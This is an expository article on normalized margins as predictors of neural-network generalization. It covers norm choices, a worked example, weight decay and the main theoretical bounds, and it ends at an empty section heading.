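# Normalized margins as predictors of generalization in neural networks: layer norms, path norms and weight decay

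## What a normalized margin is, and why the raw margin says little

The normalized margin of a neural network measures how decisively the network gets its training examples right, relative to the size of its weights. Learning theory links it to accuracy on new data. Much of the interest in it comes from the hope of predicting that accuracy from the trained network and its training data, without new labeled examples.

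The networks discussed here are classifiers, which assign each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. The network multiplies the input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and repeats these steps layer after layer until it has one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Work on the theory of margins usually uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the nonlinear function. ReLU is defined by $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

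Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower a loss, which measures how poorly the network's scores fit the labels of the training examples. The training error is the fraction of training examples that the trained network gets wrong, and the test error is the same fraction for examples held back from training. The generalization gap is the test error minus the training error. A generalization measure is a number, computed from a trained network and its training data, that is meant to rank networks by this gap.

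### Why counting weights does not help

Classical theory predicts poor generalization from a model that can fit any set of labels, as large neural networks can. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a small version of the Inception image network, with about 1.65 million weights, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. With the true labels, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again. Training accuracy was still 100%, but test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. The generalization gap rose from about 14 points to about 90.

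Researchers call a network overparameterized when it has enough weights to fit every training label, even random ones. Later work has not settled why such networks generalize. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, still treated this as a fundamental open challenge, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts from the same random-label experiment.

Both Inception networks in the experiment had the same architecture, number of weights, training procedure and training error, so a measure built only from those things must have the same value for both. A measure that distinguishes them has to depend on the trained weights or the scores. Many different settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and a training algorithm tends to reach some kinds of setting rather than others, a tendency called its implicit bias. The margin is one way to describe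 which kind it reached.

### The margin, and the percentile that stands in for its minimum

For an input $x$ with correct class $y$, write $f(x)_k$ for the score of class $k$. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes:

$$\gamma(x,y)=f(x)_y-\max_{k\neq y}f(x)_k .$$

If the correct class scores 4 and the others score 2.5 and 1, the margin is 1.5. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a negative margin means it is wrong. With only two classes, a network needs only one output, whose sign gives the prediction. The labels are then $+1$ and $-1$, and the margin is the output times the label. The idea is much older than deep learning and underlies both the support vector machine, which maximizes the margin for a given size of weights, and analyses of boosting.

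A training set of 50,000 examples has 50,000 margins, and a generalization measure must summarize them in one number. The smallest margin is positive only if the network classifies every training example correctly, but it depends on a single example, which may be unusual or mislabeled. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, trained networks to add whole numbers and output the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. They used the 0.5th percentile of the training margins, the value that 0.5% of the margins fall below, because rare outliers often dominate the minimum.

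The substitution has a known price. Margin-based guarantees generally have the form

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{share of training examples with margin at most }\gamma\;+\;\frac{C}{\gamma},$$

where $C$ depends on the weights and on the amount of data. Setting $\gamma$ to the 0.5th percentile makes the first term about 0.5%, and Huang and Li accept that addition in return for a larger and steadier $\gamma$. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, paid more. They took the 10th percentile, "a robust surrogate for the minimum", for each of more than 10,000 image networks, which puts the first term at up to 10%. Their choice has stuck: *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) still uses the 10th percentile, both alone and combined with weight norms.

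A low percentile is useful only when the network has nearly fitted its training data. Once the network misclassifies more than 10% of the training examples, the 10th-percentile margin is no longer positive, and the formula above, which divides by the margin, no longer applies. This happened in the machine-translation experiments of *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022), where the 10th-percentile margin stayed negative throughout training. The paper attributes this to the large vocabulary, which makes it hard to fit every word.

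*Margin-Based Generalization for Quantum Machine Learning with Classical Data Encoding* (2026) reports the same difficulty with quantum models. The 10th-percentile margin was zero, and its inverse infinite, in 47.7% of 19,440 runs. The 25th percentile was zero in 5.9% of runs and the median in none, so the main results use the median, although every margin-based measure tracked generalization better at the lower percentiles. Those percentiles are also the first to reach zero when a network fits poorly.

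### The scaling problem

Whichever percentile one picks, the raw margin is flawed because it depends on the scale of the weights. For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. If we multiply all the weights of an $L$-layer ReLU network with no added constants (biases) by $c$, the first layer's output scales by $c$. The second layer applies weights scaled by $c$ to an input scaled by $c$, so its output scales by $c^2$. By the last layer, every score has scaled by $c^L$. A network with this property is called homogeneous.

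Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number $c^L$ doesn't change their order, so every prediction stays the same, on training and test data alike, and so does the generalization gap. But every margin becomes $c^L$ times as large. Doubling the weights of a five-layer network ($c = 2$, $L = 5$), for example, multiplies its margins by 32. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the raw margin makes no sense as a generalization measure on its own, because scaling the weights can artificially inflate it.

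Ordinary training causes some of this inflation. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Once every training example has a positive margin, scaling up all the scores pushes those probabilities closer to 1 and lowers the loss further, so the weights can keep growing long after the network has stopped making mistakes on the training set. In 2017 Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, trained the AlexNet image network on CIFAR-10 and found that the weight norms grew continually.

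They also compared the raw margins of a network trained on true labels with those of one trained on random labels. The two distributions looked alike, and they concluded that "Margins alone do not seem to say much." When they divided each margin by a measure of the size of the weights, the distributions separated, and the network with random labels had the smaller normalized margins. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, later reproduced that ordering on a small set of handwritten digits, then reversed it by changing how they trained the networks. Normalization removes the scaling problem, but the normalized margin may not govern generalization.

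The general recipe, in the form Farhang and colleagues give it, is

$$\bar\gamma(x,y)=\frac{\gamma(x,y)}{\|w\|_\star\,\|x\|_\dagger}.$$

Here $\|w\|_\star$ is any measure of weight size that is multiplied by $c^L$ when all the weights are multiplied by $c$, and $\|x\|_\dagger$ is a measure of input size that grows in proportion to the input. The second factor is needed because doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases also doubles its scores. If all inputs have the same length, this factor is constant, and many authors leave it out.

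A margin can be made independent of scale in other ways. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, subtract the average wrong score from the correct score and divide by the standard deviation of the wrong scores. Rescaling does not change this ratio either, but it is computed without the weights, so it is not a normalized margin in the sense used here.

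### What to divide by

The recipe doesn't specify the denominator, and papers have used several. Most take a norm of each weight matrix, a single number that measures its size, and multiply the norms of all the layers together. Papers often call such a number a "layer norm", as Huang and Li do in their plot labels. This is unrelated to LayerNorm, an operation in many networks that rescales the signals passing between layers.

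The spectral norm of a matrix $A$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector:

$$\|A\|_\sigma=\max_{z\neq 0}\frac{\|Az\|_2}{\|z\|_2}.$$

ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the product $\prod_l\|W_l\|_\sigma$ over the weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ limits how far the output can move when the input moves by one unit. In a network with a single output, the input must therefore move at least as far as the spectrally normalized margin, which is the margin divided by this product, before the prediction can flip.

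The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, $\|A\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2}$. It is cheaper to compute, and it is the norm closest to weight decay, which works on squared weights. The two norms constrain each other. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns,

$$\frac{\|A\|_F}{\sqrt{\min(m,n)}}\;\le\;\|A\|_\sigma\;\le\;\|A\|_F .$$

In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the Frobenius norm can be anywhere from 1 to about 22.6 times the spectral norm, and these factors multiply across layers. Two networks can therefore rank one way by the spectral product and the other way by the Frobenius product. A normalization can also combine the two norms. For two-layer ReLU networks with first layer $W$ and second layer $V$, Huang and Li divide the margin by $\|V\|_\sigma\|W\|_F$.

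Bartlett and colleagues multiply the spectral product by a correction factor. It uses the $(2,1)$ norm, $\|A\|_{2,1}=\sum_j\|A_{:,j}\|_2$, which takes the Euclidean length of each column and adds the lengths up. They apply it to the transposed weight matrix, so in effect it adds up, unit by unit, the length of each unit's incoming weights. For a ReLU network the result, called the spectral complexity, is

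$$R_w=\left(\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|_\sigma\right)\left(\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_l^{\top}-M_l^{\top}\|_{2,1}^{2/3}}{\|W_l\|_\sigma^{2/3}}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The $M_l$ are reference matrices chosen before seeing the data. For AlexNet, Bartlett and colleagues set them to zero. The correction factor then stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by $c$, so $R_w$ grows by a factor of $c^L$, as it should.

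The largest row $\ell_1$ norm, $\|V\|_{1,\infty}=\max_k\sum_j|V_{kj}|$, is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $V$. Huang and Li use it for two-layer networks with a sine in place of ReLU, whose scores are $V\sin(Wx)$. A sine always lies between $-1$ and $1$, so no score can exceed the sum of absolute values in its row of $V$. Making $W$ larger changes the function but cannot push the scores past this bound, so only the scale of $V$ needs to be divided out.

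The path norm does not treat the layers as separate blocks. A path runs from one input through one unit in each layer to one output. Multiply the absolute weights along it, then add up these products over all paths. With a single output and one hidden layer this is

$$\|w\|_{\text{path}}=\sum_{j}|v_j|\sum_{i}|W_{ji}| ,$$

where $W_{ji}$ connects input $i$ to hidden unit $j$ and $v_j$ connects that unit to the output. A squared version uses squared weights in place of absolute ones. The number of paths explodes with depth, but nobody has to list them. Jiang and colleagues square every weight, feed the network an input made entirely of ones, and sum the outputs. Since this sum grows by $c^{2L}$, they divide it by the squared margin.

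### A worked example

Take a two-layer ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The first layer's weight matrix is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, so each hidden unit depends on only one input. The output weights are $(1,2)$. The input is $(1,0)$ and its label is $+1$.

The hidden units compute 3 and 0, and the output is $3\cdot1+0\cdot2=3$. The label is $+1$, so the margin is also 3. Two paths have nonzero weight, so the path norm is $3\cdot1+1\cdot2=5$. The spectral norms are 3 for the first layer and $\sqrt5$ for the second, with product 6.71. The Frobenius norms are $\sqrt{10}$ and $\sqrt5$, with product 7.07. The input has length 1, so it doesn't affect the normalized margin.

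| | Original weights | All weights doubled | First hidden unit rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (diagonal) | 3, 1 | 6, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Output weights | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 2 |
| Margin | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Path norm | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Spectral product | 6.71 | 26.83 | 3.61 |
| Frobenius product | 7.07 | 28.28 | 5.10 |
| Margin / path norm | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Margin / spectral product | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
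| Margin / Frobenius product | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Doubling all the weights quadruples the margin and quadruples every denominator, so none of the normalized margins moves. That is the scaling problem solved.

The last column shows the result of dividing the first hidden unit's incoming weight by 3 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 3. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so the two changes cancel and the network's output is the same for every input. The path-normalized margin stays at 0.60, because the product of the weights along each path is unchanged. The other normalized margins change even though the function is the same. The spectral one nearly doubles, to 0.83, and the Frobenius one rises to 0.59, just short of the 0.60 it reaches when each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are equal in size. The margin divided by spectral complexity,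 with reference matrices of zero, goes from 0.14 to 0.20.

So a normalized margin that uses a product of layer norms can differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function. Both spectral values, 0.45 and 0.83, are still valid safe distances, since the nearest input at which this network's output falls to zero is one unit away, and 0.83 is the tighter guarantee. But networks with identical outputs have identical test errors, so the difference between the two values reflects something other than generalization.

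### Weight decay and the two open questions

Weight decay is the standard way to keep weights small, and it comes in two forms. The penalty form adds a term to the loss, so that training minimizes $f(\theta)+\frac{\lambda'}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $f$ for the original loss and $\lambda'$ for the strength of the penalty. The decoupled form leaves the loss alone and shrinks the weights directly at each step:

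$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_t-\alpha\nabla f(\theta_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and $\nabla f$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, trace this version to a 1988 paper by Hanson and Pratt.

The penalty and decoupled forms of weight decay are equivalent for plain stochastic gradient descent, which follows the gradient on small batches of examples. The gradient of the penalty is $\lambda'\theta$, so a step on the penalized loss multiplies the weights by $1-\alpha\lambda'$ before applying the gradient of the original loss, and setting $\lambda'=\lambda/\alpha$ gives the decoupled update. The two forms differ for Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Under the penalty form, Adam divides the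 shrinking term too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the others, whereas decoupled decay shrinks all weights at the same rate. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports that the two forms also differ for gradient descent with momentum.

AdamW is Loshchilov and Hutter's name for Adam with decoupled weight decay. In 2017 they reported that it improved test error on image data by a relative 15% over Adam with the penalty. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), AdamW became widely adopted, and the largest training runs are now moving to Muon, a newer optimizer, also with decoupled decay. A theorem about the penalty form therefore does not automatically apply to the networks people train today.

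Weight decay doesn't necessarily raise normalized margins, even though it makes the denominator smaller. As the example shows, shrinking every weight by the same factor shrinks the margin and the denominator in the same proportion, so their ratio doesn't change. Decay can raise the ratio only by changing some weights relative to others while the loss keeps the training examples correctly classified. Experimental results on whether this happens are mixed. In 2017, Bartlett and colleagues varied the weight decay penalty on AlexNet and saw no visible shift in normalized margins. In 2025, Huang and Li used decoupled weight decay and saw normalized margins and test accuracy rise together until the decay became strong enough to reduce training accuracy.

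Two empirical questions remain. The first is whether the normalized margin predicts test accuracy across networks that differ in more than one respect. The second is whether weight decay, when it improves test accuracy, does so by changing the normalized margin or affects the two separately.

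## Theory: generalization bounds built on products of layer norms

A counting argument from learning theory gives a reason to expect the normalized margin to predict test accuracy. A network that errs on 10% of new inputs has a probability of $0.9^{1000}$, or about $2^{-152}$, of classifying 1,000 independent examples correctly. Training picks the network after seeing the examples, so the number of candidates also matters. If 100 bits are enough to identify any candidate, there are at most $2^{100}$ candidates, and the chance that any candidate with an error rate of at least 10% fits all 1,000 examples is at most about $2^{-52}$. If it takes 10,000 bits, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

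A trained network's weights take up millions of bits, but most of those bits are unnecessary if the network has a large normalized margin on every training example. We can then round the weights coarsely without changing any training prediction, and the rounded network takes few bits to describe. How coarsely we can round depends on how wide the margins are relative to how fast the output changes as the weights change, and a product of layer norms limits that rate.

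### The theorem of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky

Bartlett and colleagues made this precise in 2017. Let the $n$ training examples be independent draws from any distribution. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over those draws, every network $f$ with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ and every margin $\gamma>0$ satisfy

$$\Pr\big[f\text{ misclassifies }(x,y)\big]\;\le\;\hat E_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_2\,R_w}{\gamma\, n}\,\ln h+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

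The left side is the error rate on new examples from the same distribution. The term $\hat E_\gamma(f)$ on the right is the share of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$. $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and $\|X\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. $R_w$ is the spectral complexity, which is the product of the spectral norms times the correction factor built from $(2,1)$ norms. $h$ is the largest width in the network, counting the input as a layer, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem also covers nonlinear functions other than ReLU, provided they map zero to zero. A function that can stretch distances by up to a factor of $\rho$ multiplies $R_w$ by $\rho$, which is 1 for ReLU.

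If no input is longer than $B$, then $\|X\|_2\le B\sqrt n$, and the main term is at most

$$\frac{B\,R_w}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\ln h}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first factor is one over the normalized margin, so doubling the normalized margin halves the term. Having four times as much data would have the same effect.

The theorem's inequality holds for all $\gamma$ at once, so we may choose $\gamma$ after training, for example as a low percentile of the margins. It also holds for all weights at once, including different weights that compute the same function, so we may use the rescaling with the smallest $R_w$.

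### How the proof works

The proof first replaces the error count with the ramp loss, which has no jumps. The ramp loss of an example is 1 if its margin is zero or less, 0 if its margin is at least $\gamma$, and falls linearly in between. Its average is at least the error rate and at most the share of examples with margin at most $\gamma$. Changing a network's output by a distance $\varepsilon$ changes the margin by at most $2\varepsilon$ and the ramp loss by at most $2\varepsilon/\gamma$, so the proof can use a coarser approximation of the output when $\gamma$ is larger.

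By a standard result, the ramp loss on new data then exceeds the ramp loss on the training data by at most twice the Rademacher complexity, plus a small term that allows for an unrepresentative training sample. If each training example is given a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, the Rademacher complexity measures how closely the losses of the best-suited network in the class can line up with those signs. A high value means that the class can fit noise. Bartlett and colleagues bound this quantity by counting how many networks in the class are distinguishable at a given precision $\varepsilon$. They do this with a cover, a finite list of outputs such that the output of every network in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of one entry. The logarithm of the list's length plays the role of the number of bits.

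**Covering one layer.** Let $Z$ hold the data entering a layer, one example per row, and suppose that the layer's weights satisfy $\|W^\top\|_{2,1}\le b$. The product $ZW^\top$ is a weighted average of very simple matrices. Each of them has a single nonzero column, which is a rescaled column of $Z$ with a plus or minus sign, and there are at most $2h^2$ of them. Now draw $k$ of these simple matrices at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and average them. The expected squared error is at most $b^2\|Z\|_2^2/k$, so some choice of $k=b^2\|Z\|_2^2/\varepsilon^2$ simple matrices (rounded up) comes within $\varepsilon$ of the true product. There are at most $(2h^2)^k$ such choices, so the logarithm of the cover's length is at most

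$$\frac{b^2\,\|Z\|_2^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln(2h^2),$$

apart from the rounding. Width appears only inside the logarithm. This is why the theorem uses the $(2,1)$ norm. The same argument with a Frobenius norm brings in a further factor of the width.

**Carrying the error through the layers.** Write $Z_l$ for the true output of layer $l$ and $\hat Z_l$ for its approximation. Two errors combine at each layer: the old one, which the weights may stretch, and a new one of size $\varepsilon_l$ from the layer's own cover. Since ReLU never increases distances,

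$$\|Z_l-\hat Z_l\|_2\;\le\;\|W_l\|_\sigma\,\|Z_{l-1}-\hat Z_{l-1}\|_2+\varepsilon_l .$$

An error made in layer $l$ can therefore reach the output multiplied by the spectral norms of all later layers, and $\varepsilon_l$ has to be smaller by that factor. Meanwhile, the earlier layers may have stretched the data entering layer $l$ by the product of *their* spectral norms, and larger data need a longer cover. The later layers and the earlier layers together supply every spectral norm except that of layer $l$ itself. With $s_l$ for the spectral norm of layer $l$, $b_l$ for its $(2,1)$ norm and $\alpha_l$ for the share of the total error $\varepsilon$ allotted to it, the cost of covering layer $l$ is proportional to

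$$\frac{\|X\|_2^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^L s_j^2\Big)\frac{(b_l/s_l)^2}{\alpha_l^2}.$$

The full product of spectral norms appears in every layer's contribution to the bound on the log covering number. The error $\varepsilon$ must then be divided among the layers, with layer $l$ getting a share $\alpha_l$. Making $\alpha_l$ proportional to $(b_l/s_l)^{2/3}$ minimizes the sum of the contributions, which comes to $\|X\|_2^2R_w^2/\varepsilon^2$ times a logarithm. The exponents $2/3$ and $3/2$ in the spectral complexity $R_w$ come from this minimization.

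**Dudley's entropy integral** approximates each network through a chain of covers, each twice as fine as the last, which avoids having to choose a single cover that is either inaccurate or large. The resulting bound on the Rademacher complexity is roughly $\frac{12}{n}\int\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon$, where $N(\varepsilon)$ is the size of the cover at precision $\varepsilon$. Here $\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so each halving of $\varepsilon$ adds the same amount, and the whole chain adds only a factor of about $\ln n$. With the $2/\gamma$ from the ramp loss, the bound is $\|X\|_2R_w/(\gamma n)$ times logarithmic factors.

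The result so far requires choosing limits on the norms before seeing the data. Bartlett and colleagues remove this requirement by applying the result to a grid of possible limits and splitting the failure probability $\delta$ among them.

### How much of the bound is necessary

The product of spectral norms is a necessary part of the bound. Bartlett and colleagues show that the Rademacher complexity of the class of ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most $r$ grows at least in proportion to $r\|X\|_2$. Their argument reduces the networks to linear ones, which already have this much complexity. But the lower bound doesn't contain the correction factor, so it leaves open whether that part of $R_w$ is needed.

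Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, narrowed the gap between the upper and lower bounds. For networks of width $h$ with bounds on their spectral norms alone, they found a lower bound larger by a factor of $\sqrt h$. Some dependence on width is therefore unavoidable if only the spectral norms are bounded. The extra factor disappears for Frobenius norms. These lower bounds concern the worst network in a class, though, and a network found by gradient descent could generalize much better.

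### Two other routes, and how the bounds compare

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) proves a similar bound by adding noise to the weights instead of rounding them. PAC-Bayes theorems bound the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution around the trained weights. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far this distribution is from one chosen before seeing the data. If the first distribution is Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ around the weights $w$, and the second is the same noise around zero, the divergence is at most $\|w\|_2^2/(2s^2)$. More noise gives a tighter bound, so the result depends on how much noise can be added before the network's predictions change.

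Their perturbation lemma answers it. If noise $U_l$ is added to each layer, with $\|U_l\|_\sigma\le\|W_l\|_\sigma/L$, the output moves by at most

$$e\,B\Big(\prod_{l}\|W_l\|_\sigma\Big)\sum_{l}\frac{\|U_l\|_\sigma}{\|W_l\|_\sigma},$$

where $e\approx2.718$. Neyshabur and colleagues choose the noise so that, with probability at least one half, no output score moves by more than $\gamma/4$. The main term of their bound is then, up to logarithms,

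$$\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\prod_l\|W_l\|_\sigma\Big)\sqrt{L^2h\sum_l\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_\sigma^2}} .$$

Neyshabur and colleagues give a much shorter proof, but they acknowledge that their bound is never better than the final version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) questions whether the argument needs the perturbation lemma.

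Golowich and colleagues used Frobenius norms throughout. Earlier proofs of this kind removed one layer at a time and picked up a factor of 2 for each ReLU, which left $2^L$ in the bound. Golowich and colleagues moved these factors inside a logarithm, which turns $2^L$ into $\sqrt L$. They then removed the explicit dependence on depth altogether. If the product of the Frobenius norms is bounded and the product of the spectral norms is not tiny, then a very deep network must have at least one layer whose Frobenius and spectral norms are nearly equal. Such a layer is close to rank one, so it passes on little more than a single number. The layers after it then compute something close to a function of one variable, and such functions are simple however many layers it takes to compute them. The resulting bound falls more slowly, as $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$.

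The table compares the bounds for single-output networks, leaving out logarithms, constants and the common factor $B/\gamma$. The last two columns give their values for two extreme kinds of $h\times h$ layer with spectral norm 1: orthogonal layers, which preserve all lengths and have Frobenius norm $\sqrt h$, and rank-one layers with equal entries, which have Frobenius norm 1. For simplicity, all $L$ layers are treated as square.

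| Bound | Norms multiplied across layers | Explicit depth factor | Explicit width factor | Rate in $n$ | Orthogonal layers | Rank-one layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | Spectral | None | None | $n^{-1/2}$ | $L^{3/2}h$ | $L^{3/2}h^{1/2}$ |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | Spectral | $L$ | $h^{1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $L^{3/2}h$ | $L^{3/2}h^{1/2}$ |
| Golowich and colleagues, first form | Frobenius | $L^{1/2}$ | None | $n^{-1/2}$ | $L^{1/2}h^{L/2}$ | $L^{1/2}$ |
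| Golowich and colleagues, size-independent form | Frobenius | None | None | $n^{-1/4}$ | $L^{1/2}h^{L/2}$ | 1 |

"None" in the first row is slightly too favorable, because depth and width still enter through the correction factor. The Frobenius bounds are far better for rank-one layers but far too loose to be useful for orthogonal ones. With five orthogonal layers of width 512, the first form needs more than $512^5$ examples, about 35 trillion, before it becomes nontrivial. Golowich and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive in practice", since a Frobenius norm of 2 in each layer contributes a factor of $2^L$. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) later refined their result by using both norms of each layer.

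In the orthogonal column, the spectral bounds are worse than the parameter counting they were meant to replace, even though the product of norms is 1. They scale as $L^{3/2}h/\sqrt n$, while bounds based on the number of weights scale as $Lh/\sqrt n$. Neyshabur and colleagues calculate that their bound beats parameter counting only if the Frobenius norm of each layer is well below $\sqrt{h/L}$ times its spectral norm, which requires the layers to be close to low rank.

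### How large the bounds are in practice

A bound is vacuous if it guarantees no more than random guessing would achieve. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, describe the classical norm-based bounds as "largely vacuous by large margins". We can check how large from a version of the 2017 theorem that Bartlett and colleagues state with explicit constants, for norm limits fixed in advance. Its main term is

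$$\frac{72\,\|X\|_2\,\ln(2h)\,\ln(n)}{\gamma\,n}\,R_w .$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. Suppose every image is scaled to length one and a fully connected five-layer network has no layer wider than the input. Then $R_w/\gamma$ cannot be arbitrarily small, whatever the weights. The output is never longer than the product of the spectral norms, so no margin exceeds $\sqrt2$ times that product. If the reference matrices are zero, the correction factor is at least $5^{3/2}\approx11.2$, because the $(2,1)$ norm in it is never smaller than the spectral norm. The main term is therefore at least 240 for any such network that has at least one training example with a margin above $\gamma$.

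It bounds an error rate, which cannot exceed 1. With the same architecture and the best conceivable weights, bringing the term below 1 would take about 13 billion training images. Better constants would lower these figures, but real weights would raise them because they are far from the best conceivable ones.

Some PAC-Bayes bounds do give informative values. Neyshabur and colleagues cite one that Dziugaite and Roy optimized numerically in 2017, but it applies to a network with random noise in its weights and is hard to transfer to the original network. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) singles out a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound whose main term consists of Frobenius norms. This bound holds only for two-layer networks, and Ledent and colleagues add that it covers only two smooth nonlinear functions and replaces the training error with an average over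 random networks.

### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the spectral bounds can be wrong about whether generalization improves or worsens. This is a more serious flaw than being too large by a constant factor, since a bound with only that flaw might still describe correctly how generalization changes. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on subsets of the MNIST handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. They stopped each run once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data were comparable.

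With more training data, the test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$. The product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and the bounds of Bartlett and Neyshabur and their colleagues grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, despite the $\sqrt n$ in their denominators. At these rates, ten times as much data lowers the test error by 63% and makes the bounds almost five times as high. Because the margin threshold $\gamma$ stayed at 10, the spectrally normalized margin at that threshold shrank about tenfold while the networks improved. Choosing a larger $\gamma$ did not solve the problem. Training with larger batches reduced the bounds' growth, so the growth depends on how the networks are trained.

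Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the growth to uniform convergence, which all the proofs above use. A uniform convergence bound holds for every network in a class at once, on nearly every training set. They construct a case where every such bound fails, even if the class contains only the classifiers that training produces.

The classifier is linear. Each input has a short part that reveals the label and a noise part with many more dimensions than there are training examples. Starting from zero weights, one pass of gradient descent learns the correct direction for the first part. For the second, it sums the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. On a new example, the signal contributes about 4 to the margin and the noise almost nothing, so the prediction is correct. On a training example, the signal again contributes about 4, but the noise adds about 32 more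 because the weights include that example's own noise.

Flipping the sign of the noise in every training example changes the margin to about $4-32=-28$, so the classifier gets the whole flipped set wrong. The flipped set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A bound that holds for this classifier on nearly all likely training sets must therefore allow for a gap of nearly 100% between training and test error, even though the true test error is close to zero.

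The same thing happened with a two-layer ReLU network that Nagarajan and Kolter trained to tell apart two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell with more data, but it misclassified every training point after they moved the point onto the other sphere and switched its label.

This example is especially awkward for using training margins to predict generalization, since margins on the training data are about nine times those on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter looked for similar spikes around the training points of real deep networks and found them only to a limited extent.

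Their result covers two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions. It might not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes, do not produce one. Their result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularization such as weight decay. The proven failure therefore does not cover networks trained with weight decay, which is supposed to improve their margins.

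### A limit on all bounds of this kind

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, asked whether a better formula could solve the problem. They consider any rule that estimates the test error from the trained network and its training set, which is all that a normalized margin uses. If the class of networks can label some set of $d$ inputs in every possible way, and the training set contains at most half of those inputs, no rule can be accurate to within about $1/8$ for every combination of training algorithm and labeling. Each rule fails on a large share of these combinations.

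The reason is that the rule can be given the same network and training set in two situations where the error differs. In the first, the true labels agree with a network $f$, and the training algorithm always returns $f$ if it fits the data, so the error is zero. In the second, $f$ is one of many networks that fit the training set, the algorithm returns it, and the labels of the other inputs are arbitrary. If half the inputs are unseen and $f$ gets half of those wrong, its error is $1/4$. A rule that depends only on $f$ and the training set must give the same estimate both times, so it is off by at least $1/8$ in one of them.

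The rule can still estimate test error poorly even when it takes into account which algorithm trained the network. Gastpar and colleagues prove that an algorithm that learns certain families of functions well must have a test error that is hard to estimate on some tasks. For parity functions, which output whether a chosen subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones, they show that no estimate is reliably within $0.25$ of the true error.

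Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that how far this counts against margin bounds is debatable. Their theorem requires a bound to be accurate on every labeling, including arbitrary ones, and nobody needs a bound to be tight for photographs with arbitrary labels. It doesn't show that a particular bound is loose for a particular algorithm on a particular task. They advise stating with each bound the kind of data or algorithm for which it is supposed to be tight. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues has no such condition, since it holds for any distribution, and it must be loose on many of them.

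### Newer bounds depend less on the product

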